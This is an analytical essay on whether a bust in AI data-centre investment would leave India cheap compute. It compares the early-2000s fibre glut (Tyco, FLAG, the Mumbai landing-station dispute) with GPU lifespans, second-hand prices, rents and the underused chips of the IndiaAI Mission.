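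The network also didn't reach India. When an engineer pointed out on a mailing list that Tyco had no cables in the Indian Ocean, Ramasubramanian (2004) replied in *VSNL buys Tyco submarine cable network for $130m* that VSNL was expanding worldwide and could use whatever Tyco had laid. VSNL was planning its own cable from India to Singapore. American security and telecoms agencies examined the purchase for nearly six months, according to Converge Digest's *VSNL secures US gov approvals*, and it closed in mid-2005. Business Standard's *VSNL completes acquisition of Tyco* reports that the $130 million price excluded some liabilities that VSNL took on.

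### Reliance buys FLAG

FLAG Telecom (Fiberoptic Link Around the Globe) opened its first cable in 1997. The cable ran 28,000 km from Britain to Japan, with a landing in India, and cost about $1.5 billion, according to Bell Atlantic's *World's Longest Undersea Fiber Cable Commences Europe* (1997). Bell Atlantic, an American phone company, held about 38%, and the other backers included Saudi, Thai and Japanese companies. A transatlantic cable followed for $1.1 billion, according to Lightwave's *FLAG Atlantic completes southern cable splice*. A third system, around north-east Asia, needed about $800 million, some of it from a partner, Level 3.

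IJGlobal's *Asia-Pacific Telecoms Deal of the Year 2001* celebrated the financing of that third system. FLAG sold capacity in advance and treated the payments almost like shareholders' money, and a market study suggested that the region had enough demand for the new capacity. Many of the advance buyers were FLAG's own main shareholders, which somewhat resembles the circular finance in AI. A source close to the deal praised FLAG's finances as very conservative.

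FLAG went bankrupt in April 2002. Banks demanded early repayment from its Atlantic subsidiary, which put the parent company in default on its bonds. FLAG listed $3.3 billion of assets and $2.6 billion of debts, according to The Royal Gazette's *Flag enters bankruptcy*.

Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, bought the reorganised company in January 2004 for $211 million. A private equity firm had offered $220 million and an unnamed bidder $240 million, but Reliance had already secured promises from holders of 45.7% of the shares, according to Business Standard's *Reliance buys Flag for Rs 950 crore*. The largest holder was a fund that specialised in distressed investments, so Reliance was buying from investors experienced in profiting from bankruptcies.

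The table compares these sales with a fifth sale, of a transatlantic cable owned by the bankrupt Canadian company 360networks. Its figures come from a BusinessWeek article that a reader reposted under Le Maistre's report.

| Network | Cost or earlier value | Later price | Price as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyco Global Network | $2.5–3 billion | $130 million | 4–5% |
| FLAG | about $3.4 billion for three systems | $211 million | 6% |
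| Asia Global Crossing | $2.3 billion of listed assets | $120 million | 5% |
| Global Crossing | over $10 billion | $250 million for 61.5% of shares | about 4% for all the shares |
| 360networks' Atlantic cable | $770 million at one time | $17 million | 2% |

The percentages are rough, because they compare building costs with book values and leave out debts and other obligations that came with the networks. They are still far below the 40% in the earlier example of a distressed data centre.

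FLAG's cables outlasted Reliance's ownership. Under Reliance, FLAG ordered $1.5 billion of new cable, as ABC News' *Fujitsu Wins Cable Contract* reports. Its successor, Global Cloud Xchange, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with a plan to cut its debt by $150 million and pass to new owners, according to Business Standard's *RCom's undersea cable unit GCX files for bankruptcy*. The British-managed fund 3i Infrastructure later bought it in a deal worth $512 million, as TelecomTV's *3i gives Global Cloud Xchange another fresh start* reports.

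In April 2026 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, renewed the transatlantic cable's licence until 2051. The cable started with a capacity of 1.2 terabits per second, and the system's design capacity is 61.2 terabits, according to the FCC's *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2026). The same notice lists TGN Atlantic, a surviving part of the Tyco network, among the cable's competitors.

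### The bottleneck in Mumbai

Cheap undersea capacity didn't automatically make capacity cheap in India. An undersea cable comes ashore at a landing station, where the station's owner connects it to domestic networks. VSNL owned the Mumbai station that FLAG's cable used.

A week before the sale to Reliance, FLAG complained to the US government about VSNL. FLAG said in its *USTR Section 1377 Request for Comments Concerning Compliance with Telecommunications Trade Agreements* (2004) that after almost a year of negotiation VSNL had agreed to let it activate only 15 circuits, about 12% of the cable's original capacity, and had then refused to switch on six of them. FLAG also wanted to install new equipment, at its own expense, that would raise the cable's capacity from 10 to at least 80 gigabits per second. VSNL would not co-operate, although the operators of all eight landing points west of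 India had done so.

VSNL's charges were also high. It wanted $300,000 per circuit for access to the station. It charged another $300,000, plus about $49,000 a year, for the connection to an Indian carrier, which FLAG described as a cable between two rooms in the same building. For 15 circuits, the access charge alone came to $4.5 million. FLAG estimated that three comparable stations elsewhere had cost about $706,000 on average.

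FLAG was a competitor with an interest in the outcome. But VSNL itself reported that the maximum prices India's telecoms regulator set for international leased circuits in March 2005 were substantially lower than what it had been charging. VSNL challenged the order and a tribunal struck it down. The regulator issued another in September, which VSNL also challenged, but lost. The new limits took effect on November 29, 2005, nearly four years after Global Crossing's bankruptcy. From January 2006 the government also cut the entry fee for international long-distance operators from Rs 250 million to Rs 25 million.

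An Indian company became one of the world's main owners of undersea cable while, if FLAG's account is right, it was keeping bandwidth scarce at home. Its customers needed a regulator to get their share of the gain. For India, owning cheap infrastructure and having access to it are separate aims, and a plan for AI could easily achieve only one.

### How much did cheap bandwidth do for Indian IT?

A popular account credits the fibre glut with the rise of India's IT and outsourcing industry. Some people at the time saw a connection. A comment on the Tyco deal in LIRNEasia's *VSNL adds global backbone by acquiring Tyco* (2004) stressed that VSNL could now serve outsourcing firms from end to end. FLAG argued that scarce and expensive circuits were discouraging American companies from opening call centres in India, and that carriers could not easily buy backup capacity on a second cable. A call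 centre cannot do business while its line is down, so cheaper and more reliable links must have helped.

The timing suggests that they were not the main cause. Tata Consultancy Services had already made the largest initial share sale by a private company in Indian history before VSNL agreed to buy the Tyco network, according to Converge Digest's *Tata VSNL to acquire Tyco Global*. The limits on leased-circuit prices came a year later. An earlier effect is possible, because prices had been falling on other routes and a newer cable already linked India to Singapore. But the industry was large before the two big purchases could have helped it much.

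Wages also appear to have mattered more than circuit charges. One of the disputed Mumbai circuits could carry about 1,900 ordinary phone calls at once. With the two one-off charges spread over five years, at $120,000 a year, and the annual fee added, the total was $169,000 a year, or about $90 per line, excluding the undersea capacity itself. An American call-centre worker earned many thousands of dollars a year more than an Indian one, so even charges that FLAG called exorbitant would not have cancelled the saving for a company that could fill the circuit. They would have been a more serious obstacle for a company that used only a tenth of it, which would have paid about $900 a year per line.

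Software work needs even less bandwidth. India had large numbers of English-speaking engineers, and from 1991 the government's software technology parks offered exporters tax relief and satellite links. Skills, low wages and policy got the industry started, and cheap bandwidth probably helped it expand, especially into call centres and other work that has to happen live. The lesson for planners is that the glut was valuable to India because companies there already had customers abroad and staff ready to do the work.

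### From Perez to the productive bubble

The economist Carlota Perez proposes a general explanation for this pattern in the 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. Perez distinguishes financial capital, which moves to wherever returns look highest, from production capital, the businesses that make and sell things. When a major new technology appears, financial capital pours in and funds infrastructure that businesses would not build on the basis of their current sales. This stage, which Perez calls the installation period, ends in a frenzy, when share prices no longer reflect earnings, and then usually a crash. In the deployment period that follows, production capital takes the lead and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

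Perez argues that the last step can happen only after governments and companies change their rules and habits, much as India's regulator had to deal with the landing station. The theory is also more useful for organising history than for forecasting. It rests on five technological revolutions since the 1770s, and the boundary between two periods is far easier to identify once both are over.

*The AI Investment Cycle* uses Perez's theory to argue that AI is a productive bubble. The paper first explains why sensible companies might overbuild together, using the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle from game theory. Suppose two rivals are each deciding whether to invest heavily in AI. If neither invests, each scores 3. If only one invests, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both invest, each scores 2. Investing gives the better score whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead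 of 1), so both invest and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. The scores are the author's assumptions, so the example shows only that overbuilding can be rational, not that it is happening.

According to the paper, the infrastructure is "highly likely" to survive even if the companies that built the data centres fail, and its value will depend on how quickly organisations learn to use AI.

That prediction of survival is the weakest part of the comparison. Engineers could multiply a cable's capacity by replacing the equipment at its ends, whereas most of an AI data centre's cost is in chips that age within a few years. In July the paper also took comfort that the biggest builders were paying out of their own profits. They increasingly rely on borrowing, which makes AI more like the indebted railways and cable companies and makes forced sales more likely, at least among the weaker builders.

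### What the favourable cases leave out

People remember the railways and the fibre boom because both left something useful. A fair test of whether booms do so would include ones that left little, such as the cryptocurrency boom described in the Takshashila paper. At its peak, speculative trading outweighed the underlying economic activity by an estimated 1,000 to 1, and broad use never arrived. Gildea's historical count of busts doesn't answer the question either, because it measures how often booms collapsed, not how often anyone used what remained. Even in fibre, not every planned cable was completed. FLAG abandoned a link between Asia and the United States because it could not raise the money.

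The benefits can also take a long time to arrive. Electrification took about 30 years from the first available electric motors to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign the whole factory floor. The bust itself can also take years to come. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, warned of "irrational exuberance" in 1996, and share prices kept rising for more than three years. A government that saves its AI budget for a crash may spend years without the compute its researchers and companies need.

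Someone also has to bear the losses. By early 2002 the telecoms bust had destroyed some 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of investors' paper wealth, according to The Royal Gazette. India was unusually lucky in the fibre bust, because most of the investors who had overpaid were abroad. But when investors overbuilt power plants in India, Indian banks bore much of the loss.

Buying at the bottom of the market doesn't protect a company from later mistakes, either. Reliance's telecoms group eventually entered insolvency with debts of around $6.75 billion, according to Capacity's *Bankruptcy court adds pressure to Reliance Communications and GCX*. People close to the cable business said it was legally separate from the rest of the group, so the whole collapse should not be blamed on the FLAG purchase. But the cable business went through its own bankruptcy and ended up under foreign ownership.

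### When outsiders gained

Outsiders did well out of these busts when most of the following were true:

- The builders had finished the infrastructure before their money ran out.
- It lasted long enough for demand to catch up.
- Debt forced the owners to sell, or competition forced them to cut prices.
- The buyer had cash of its own and could cover years of running costs.
- The seller's government allowed the sale.
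- The buyer could connect the infrastructure to its own customers, and no gatekeeper at home kept the savings.
- Skilled people and paying customers were already in place.

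## What would survive an AI bust and how cheap it would be

Chips and servers, the main cost of an AI data centre, can't sit unused for as long as undersea cables did after the telecoms crash and still be useful when demand arrives. Buildings and power supplies can, but they can't be moved. A bust would therefore leave computing equipment that is much cheaper to buy than when it was new, but only moderately cheaper to use.

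| Asset | Useful life | Share of a data centre's cost | Can it move? | What else it could serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | About 4–6 years of demanding work, then a few of lighter work | More than half | Yes, but the newest racks need special power and cooling | Inference, research, scientific computing |
| Buildings and cooling | Decades for the building, about 20 years for the cooling | Much of the rest | No | Ordinary cloud computing and storage |
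| Grid connections and power plants | About 25 years or more | Much of the rest, though utilities pay for some of it | Some generators can, connections can't | Factories, homes and other users of electricity |
| Fibre | 20 years or more | Small | No, but people far away can use it | All internet traffic |
| Openly released models | The files don't wear out, but better models appear within months | None | Yes, by copying | Almost any use of AI |

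The shares are rough, but one example gives a sense of the proportions. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) prices an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022, at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. That comes to $1.09 per hour of use over six years at 70% utilisation. Electricity and data-centre space add about $0.40, so the computing equipment makes up nearly three-quarters of the total.

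### How long the chips last

Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, puts the life of a data-centre GPU at one to three years and blames constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. Zeoli traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed architect at Alphabet.

The failure rate people usually quote is also misleading, because it counts errors that mostly end with a restart, after which the chip stays in service. Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. The chips or their memory caused 220 of them, which works out to about nine a year per hundred chips. Zeoli prefers to count replacements. An American supercomputing centre replaced six chips in all while running 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. That is less than 1% a year for either type,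 although 146 days is a short test for the H100s.

Used chips can also keep working. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, the generation before the A100, and ran it for a year. Resets fixed 50 of the 58 incidents, and only one of the eight parts that broke was a GPU. But they had stress-tested the chips beforehand and discarded the weak ones, so the buyer of an untested batch should expect more failures.

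Owners usually retire chips that still work, because newer ones do more with the same power and space. According to Zeoli, Google's cloud retired its last P100s, an even older Nvidia chip, nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Nvidia also stops updating its software for old chips, which makes them gradually harder to use.

The operators of the French public supercomputer Jean Zay plan for longer equipment lifetimes. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) spreads the emissions from making the machine's H100s and servers over ten years, including a period of reuse. It assumes 20 years for the cooling equipment and 25 for the electrical equipment. These are planning assumptions, and a public laboratory doesn't have to compete with rivals with newer chips. Four to six years of demanding work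 is a more cautious estimate for a commercial owner.

### What used chips sell for

Chips that owners retire in the normal way eventually lose almost all their value. Cao and colleagues collected second-hand prices up to March 2026:

| Chip | Price when new | Second-hand price | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB), 2018 | $10,000 | $60 | 99% |
| A100 (40 GB), 2020 | $12,000 | $1,900 | 84% |
| H100, 2022 | about $32,000 | $18,500 | 42% |

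Prices for the same chip vary a lot. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished 40 GB A100s at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter had seen used ones sell for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that these are mostly asking prices and don't establish a market-wide discount.

None of these is a distressed sale. Big data centres rarely sell chips in bulk during the first three or four years, so Cao and colleagues have no prices for that period. After a bust, though, many of the chips for sale would be young. Zeoli calculates that when the number of installed chips grows by 50% a year, 61% of them are two years old or less. Lenders typically want GPU loans repaid within three to five years, so any default would probably come while the chips still had useful life left. Nobody has yet seen what happens to prices when thousands of two-year-old GPUs come up for sale at once.

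A chip sold on its own can also be cheap because it is hard to use. In March a used A100 with 80 GB of memory cost about $5,800. By September A100s were renting for at least $1.02 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. At 70% utilisation the owner would earn roughly $3,800 a year after running costs and recover the purchase price in about eighteen months. Rents had risen since March, but buyers would surely have bid up the price if the chip were all they needed to earn that return. They also need a compatible server, a network, a powered space and customers.

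### Racks, buildings and power

The newest chips are the hardest to move to another data centre. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity with about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The GB300 comes in racks of 72, so each rack needs about 150 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. An ordinary server rack draws around ten kilowatts. A buyer who got a GB300 rack cheaply would still need a building designed for it.

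Loan terms are another obstacle. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the credit agreements of three GPU cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. It also reports that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack once it is running. So when the first customer's contract ends, the owner looks for someone else to rent the computing time. A default could lead to a sale, but the lenders would often get more for a working data centre than for its parts.

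Owners could prepare for resale. *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Linda Li of the equipment-recovery company Re-Teck advises operators to plan a machine's next use before they install it. This advice could benefit Li's company, but it is sensible because buyers pay more for equipment that is easy to remove and has a documented history.

A building built for dense AI racks can house ordinary servers, though much of its expensive cooling and power capacity would then go unused. The site's grid connection may be worth more than the building, because a new owner can use it to power later generations of chips. Power plants have the widest range of other uses, since they can supply anyone on the same grid, but like the buildings and grid connections, they are of little use to people far away.

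An AI bust could benefit India even if the country acquired no second-hand AI equipment, because builders would stop placing orders and prices could fall. SemiAnalysis found that demand for AI had pushed up the prices of memory chips, optical cable, data-centre space and gas turbines. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers also need memory, and contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026.

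### Fibre and open models

Fibre would keep its value as well as it did after 2001, but it is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so even a very large discount on it would barely lower the price of compute. Fibre would mainly help by improving connections to whatever computing capacity remained.

Open-weight models are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They are already free, so getting them cheaply doesn't depend on a distressed sale. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best of them trail the leading closed models by about four months. If a developer goes bankrupt, people can keep using the copies they already have, as long as the licence allows it.

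The models would still become outdated. If funding dried up, developers might release fewer new ones, and a country that relied on them could be left with good models that nobody was improving. But even an unchanged model can be useful for translation, summarising documents or answering routine questions, and engineers can keep adapting it to local languages.

### The cost of a second-hand GPU-hour

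A simple formula shows how much of a low purchase price could reach customers:

cost per GPU-hour = purchase price ÷ remaining useful hours + running cost per hour

The remaining useful hours equal the years left, times 8,760 hours a year, times utilisation. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses essentially the same method, with a three-year life, and adds yearly maintenance at 3% of the purchase price.

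In an illustrative example that ignores interest, a company buys a GPU for $40,000 and expects to use it 70% of the time for four years. The company goes bust after two years, and a new owner buys the GPU for $10,000.

| | First owner | Second owner |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Years left | 4 | 2 |
| Hours of use | 24,528 | 12,264 |
| Purchase cost per hour | $1.63 | $0.82 |
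| Running cost per hour | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total per hour | $2.13 | $1.32 |

The second owner buys the chip at a 75% discount, but the hourly cost falls by only 38%. The first owner has already used half the chip's working hours, so the purchase cost per hour only halves, and the running cost stays at $0.50 an hour. To cut the total hourly cost by 75%, the second owner would have to get the chip for about $400.

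A longer chip life doesn't change the result very much. If the chip lasts six years instead of four, the first owner's total is $1.59 and the second owner's is $0.91, which is 43% lower. Utilisation matters more. If the second owner in the original example can keep the chip busy only 35% of the time, the purchase cost goes back up to $1.63 an hour, which wipes out the whole benefit of the 75% discount.

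Long-lived equipment, by contrast, keeps nearly all of its discount when the price is spread over its remaining life. Suppose a data centre's cooling and electrical equipment costs $20 million and lasts 20 years, which is $1 million a year. If it sells for $5 million after two years, a 75% discount, the buyer pays about $278,000 for each of the remaining 18 years, or 72% less. The cable buyers of the early 2000s had this advantage, but a buyer of AI equipment would have it only for the immovable equipment, which is the smaller part of the cost.

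### How low rents could go

In a glut, rents can drop before owners sell any chips. When a chip costs $0.50 an hour to run, even its first owner does better to rent it out for $0.60 than to leave it idle, because the extra ten cents helps to pay the debt. Below $0.50, the owner loses money on every hour rented and will eventually switch the chip off.

The rent for an A100 could stay well below Zeoli's $0.40 running cost for months. Most of that cost is the lease on data-centre space, and only about $0.05 is electricity. An owner with a year left on the lease has to pay for the space anyway, so switching the chip off saves only the $0.05. But owners would not renew their leases at such low rents, and an Indian company that built its business on them would soon have to pay more.

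Cape Fear Advisors also suggest an upper limit, since a customer won't pay more for a chip's second contract than it would cost to produce the same computing time in-house. This limit matters because some of the biggest customers of GPU clouds own data centres. Microsoft, for example, provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and CoreWeave also listed it as a competitor.

### Will today's equipment soon be obsolete?

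Some critics expect better chips to make today's equipment nearly worthless within a few years. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) recounts that the investor Michael Burry has accused big technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do. In March 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that once the company began shipping its Blackwell chips in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", meaning the generation of chips that includes the H100.

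A working chip can become worthless because of the cost of its electricity. Cao and colleagues measured the cost of running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on four generations of chip. The table gives the cost per million tokens (the word fragments a model processes) at Chinese electricity prices. The price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, is for a new one, and the other prices are for second-hand chips.

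| Chip | Electricity alone | Electricity and purchase, over three years |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | $0.07 | $0.12 |
| A100 | $0.0041 | $0.06 |
| H100 | $0.0022 | $0.08 |
| B200 | $0.0017 | $0.17 |

The comparison disadvantages the B200, because its price covers a complete system while the others cover only the GPUs. Even so, at American electricity prices, a new B200 costs $0.18 per million tokens including its purchase price, while the V100 uses $0.20 of power alone. An American company would therefore spend more running free V100s for this job than buying and running B200s. The A100 is also cheaper overall than the V100, even though the V100 cost almost nothing to buy. On a model with eight billion parameters, however, the V100 was the cheapest of the four everywhere, so whether an old chip is worth using depends on the task.

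Like the November Hindustan Times piece, other critics expect AI to move from data centres to customers' own machines. Klement (2026), in *If this is true, the hyperscalers are toast*, draws on a Stanford study that compared small models on desktop computers with leading models in the cloud. If its results hold, Klement writes, we will hardly need any data centres. Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, cites the study's finding that the best local model matched or beat a leading model on 23% of everyday queries in 2023 and 71% in 2025. Choosing the best local model for each query raised the figure to 89%.

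These results deserve to be taken seriously, but they concern everyday chat and reasoning. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the growth in demand to AI agents that work through many steps, often several at once. One such job can use as much compute as many chat queries, so the 89% of queries that a local model can handle may account for a far smaller share of the computing.

Laptops also stand idle most of the time. Novaknown's example is a $6,699 MacBook that can run OpenAI's largest open model. Used for AI two hours a day for four years, it would cost $2.29 per hour of use before electricity and serve one person, while a data-centre GPU serves many at once. The $2.29 figure overstates the cost of local AI because people buy laptops for other reasons too, but it shows why shared machines are hard to beat for heavy work.

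### Why older chips keep earning

So far, customers have kept renting the older chips. These are some of the H100's hourly rents since 2023, from Zeoli except where the table names another source:

| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental | over $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Short-term | $4.77 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
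| Early September 2026 (정) | Cloud rental | $3.28 |
| Mid-September 2026 | Short-term | $2.75 |

The different types of price can't be combined into one trend, but one-year contract prices are comparable over time, and they rose 38% in five months after Blackwell had arrived. SemiAnalysis found that providers were sold out and some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Advertised rents can overstate what customers pay: by mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 an hour while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

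The A100 is a better test because it is older. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and it now rents for $1.02 to $1.58. The price has fallen by about 18% a year but is still well over twice the running cost. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that older chips generally move to less demanding tasks, and that new data centres have typically earned back their cost within a few quarters.

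*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published in September by Ornn, which sells data on compute prices, credits part of this staying power to open models. Users can run an open model on whatever hardware is cheapest, and many long-running jobs don't need the fastest answer. On one OpenAI open model, the A100 produced text more cheaply than the H100. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90% between March and September, even though providers listed 13% more of them. Ornn doesn't claim to have shown that open models caused the rise, and its comparison of the two chips combines tests with different set-ups.

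This reply takes its evidence from a shortage, in which customers who can't get a B200 rent an H100. But in the kind of bust the Mint argument needs, they could easily get a B200. An A100 now competes with newer chips whose rents have to cover their purchase price. In a deep glut, B200 owners would also cut their rents towards running cost, and on the figures from Cao and colleagues, an A100's electricity costs 2.4 times as much per token. The oldest chips would probably lose their customers first. A bargain hunter should therefore want the newest equipment for sale, even though the oldest would have the biggest discounts.

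### Price falls that need no bust

Compute also gets cheaper because chips and models improve. The rent for an H100 fell by almost 80% between the summer of 2023 and October 2025, during the boom. Tunguz reports that GPU computing per watt has doubled about every 2.7 years, which cuts the electricity needed for a given calculation by about 23% a year. Better models help even more. Over two years, the useful work local AI did per watt rose by a factor of 5.3, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better chips.

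A planner should subtract this trend before attributing any saving to a bust. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 rents for $2.75 an hour today and that its rent would fall 18% a year even without a bust, as the A100's did. In two years it would rent for $1.85. If a bust pushed the rent down to $1.20 instead, the total fall would be $1.55, of which $0.90 would have happened anyway and $0.65 would be due to the bust.

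Technical progress could also cause the bust. Hindustan Times' *How the AI Boom Ends* (2026) predicts that demand will hold up while prices plunge "by factors of 10". If that happened to H100 rents, they would fall from $2.75 to about $0.28, less than the $0.40 it costs to run the chip. Owners would scrap their H100s, leaving very little of value behind. Customers would benefit, but from the new technology that had made the old chips worthless.

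Better technology and overbuilding both lower rents for old chips, but only overbuilding stops the newest chips from earning enough to cover their cost. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı looked at advertised rents between October 2024 and November 2026 and found the pattern expected from better technology. The median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because the mix of chips on offer changed.

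November's market turmoil didn't reverse this. On November 28, eight days after Nvidia's shares hit their low, the B200's estimated rent was $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The newer B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, while the H100 and H200 both rose. Cao and colleagues put a B200 with its share of the system at about $75,000. Over four years at 70% utilisation, and allowing a generous $1 an hour for running costs, a B200 costs about $4.06 an hour before interest. Most capacity is rented on longer contracts at other prices, but a short-term rent of more than twice the cost is a sign of shortage.

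A glut, if it came, might not last long. If there were 50% more compute than customers wanted and demand grew by 25% a year, demand would catch up in less than two years with no new building, and sooner if owners scrapped old chips. The fibre buyers could wait for regulators without losing much, but a buyer of two-year-old GPUs who waited two years for regulators would receive four-year-old ones.

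## Whether India could put the capacity to use

Second-hand chips would do India little good without people ready to use them. Mint's argument depends on such users existing and being held back by price. Since 2025 the IndiaAI Mission has offered GPUs at well below the world price, yet in early 2026 fewer than a quarter of them were in use. That counts against the argument, but it doesn't prove that Indians have no use for the chips, because the government restricts who can get the low price.

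### Rhodium's case that demand is missing

The most direct challenge to the column's assumption is *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published in late October 2026. In it, Tiwari and Goujon conclude that India is building AI compute faster than the country can use it, and they describe existing capacity as "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates".

They attribute this to weak domestic demand. India's IT companies are good at deploying AI, but they do much of that work for businesses abroad. Rhodium therefore expects India's new data centres, which generous tax breaks have helped attract, to serve mainly the customers of global cloud companies. It also thinks Chinese AI developers, who are short of chips, will want to rent India's spare compute remotely for as long as gaps in US export controls allow it. The Indian government seems to be worried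 about weak demand too, since Rhodium describes India's rules for keeping data in the country as partly an attempt to raise demand at home.

If Rhodium is right, India already leaves chips idle, and a bust would give it more of them. Idle chips don't necessarily mean weak demand, though. The people who want them may be unable to get approval or pay their share of the cost, or may need a different type of chip. Rhodium's executive summary gives no utilisation rate, so the Mission's own figures are the best place to look for why the chips are idle.

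### How the IndiaAI Mission supplies compute

India's cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years. Bhandari (2026), in *Build, Not Buy*, puts the part for compute at about Rs 4,568 crore. Most of the chips belong to private data centres, and the government subsidises their customers. The process has four steps:

1. **Companies bid to supply GPUs.** The lowest bid for each type of chip sets its hourly price. By August 2026 the government had approved 15 suppliers, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which reports a minister's reply to parliament. Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta are among the suppliers.
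2. **Users register.** IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?* lists the tests. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, for example. A startup needs official recognition, experience in AI, and either Rs 50 lakh (5 million) of yearly revenue or Rs 1 crore of funding. Students, small businesses and public bodies can also apply.
3. **Users request GPU time.** IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, which would run a server with eight GPUs for about 26 days. A committee decides on larger requests once a month. It takes applications from the 1st to the 25th and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month, so anyone who misses the January deadline by a day has to wait until March 10.
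4. **Users start work and pay.** They must start within 30 days or lose the approval. The government covers 40% of the bill for eligible users, as a minister told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, and they pay the rest to the data centre. Companies that train foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, can get a 100% subsidy, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

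The advertised Rs 65 per GPU-hour is an average over very different chips. The lowest bid for an H100 was Rs 153 an hour, according to veda.ng, a website that has compared the Mission's claims with official records. Taking off 40% leaves Rs 92, the H100 price a minister gave parliament, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The same calculation gives about Rs 194 for a B200.

Rs 92 is about a dollar. The average world market rent for an H100 was $2.74 in mid-October, so approved Indian users already get a discount of nearly two-thirds. They also pay less than the $1.20 that rents fell to in the earlier example of a bust.

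### How many chips are in use

The government's headline figure counts chips that suppliers have agreed to provide, whether or not they have installed them. A minister told parliament in March that the IndiaAI Mission had 38,231, according to IANS (2026), and Digital India, a government programme, still gave a figure of more than 38,000 in November. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) reported more than 34,000 in May 2025, but Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported around the middle of that year that suppliers had installed only about 17,300.

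The most useful breakdown comes from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its suppliers. The Economic Times reported the letter's figures, and veda.ng reproduces them:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers have committed them | 33,099 | 100% |
| IndiaAI has assigned them to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Users are running them | 7,418 | 22% |

These are press figures, not official ones. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives a much higher number, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. That is also 38%, so the paper probably counts chips that IndiaAI had assigned, whether or not anyone was running them.

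Few people are using the programme. Takshashila counted just over 300 users in February. The number of approved projects rose from 190 in March to 237 in August. Of the 190 projects in March, government bodies had 78, startups and small businesses 76, and universities and researchers 27.

Official figures on computing time are harder to interpret. According to the August reply to parliament, the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects, enough to keep 38,231 GPUs busy for only ten days. That can't be the whole programme, because Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds language models, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. The 9.3 million may leave out the companies building foundation models. A planner would also need to know how many of the sanctioned hours were used.

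### Why so many are idle

The table shows two groups of idle chips. Around 20,500 had no assigned user, and another 5,200 had one but were not running. Weak demand could explain the first group, but it is a poor explanation for the second, because users had already applied for those chips and been approved.

Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the underuse to slow allocation, long deployment times and users' lack of money. The lack of money partly supports the Mint column. Even after the subsidy, 1,000 H100s cost about Rs 6.6 crore a month, which is a lot for a young company, so a lower price would help some users who already have approval.

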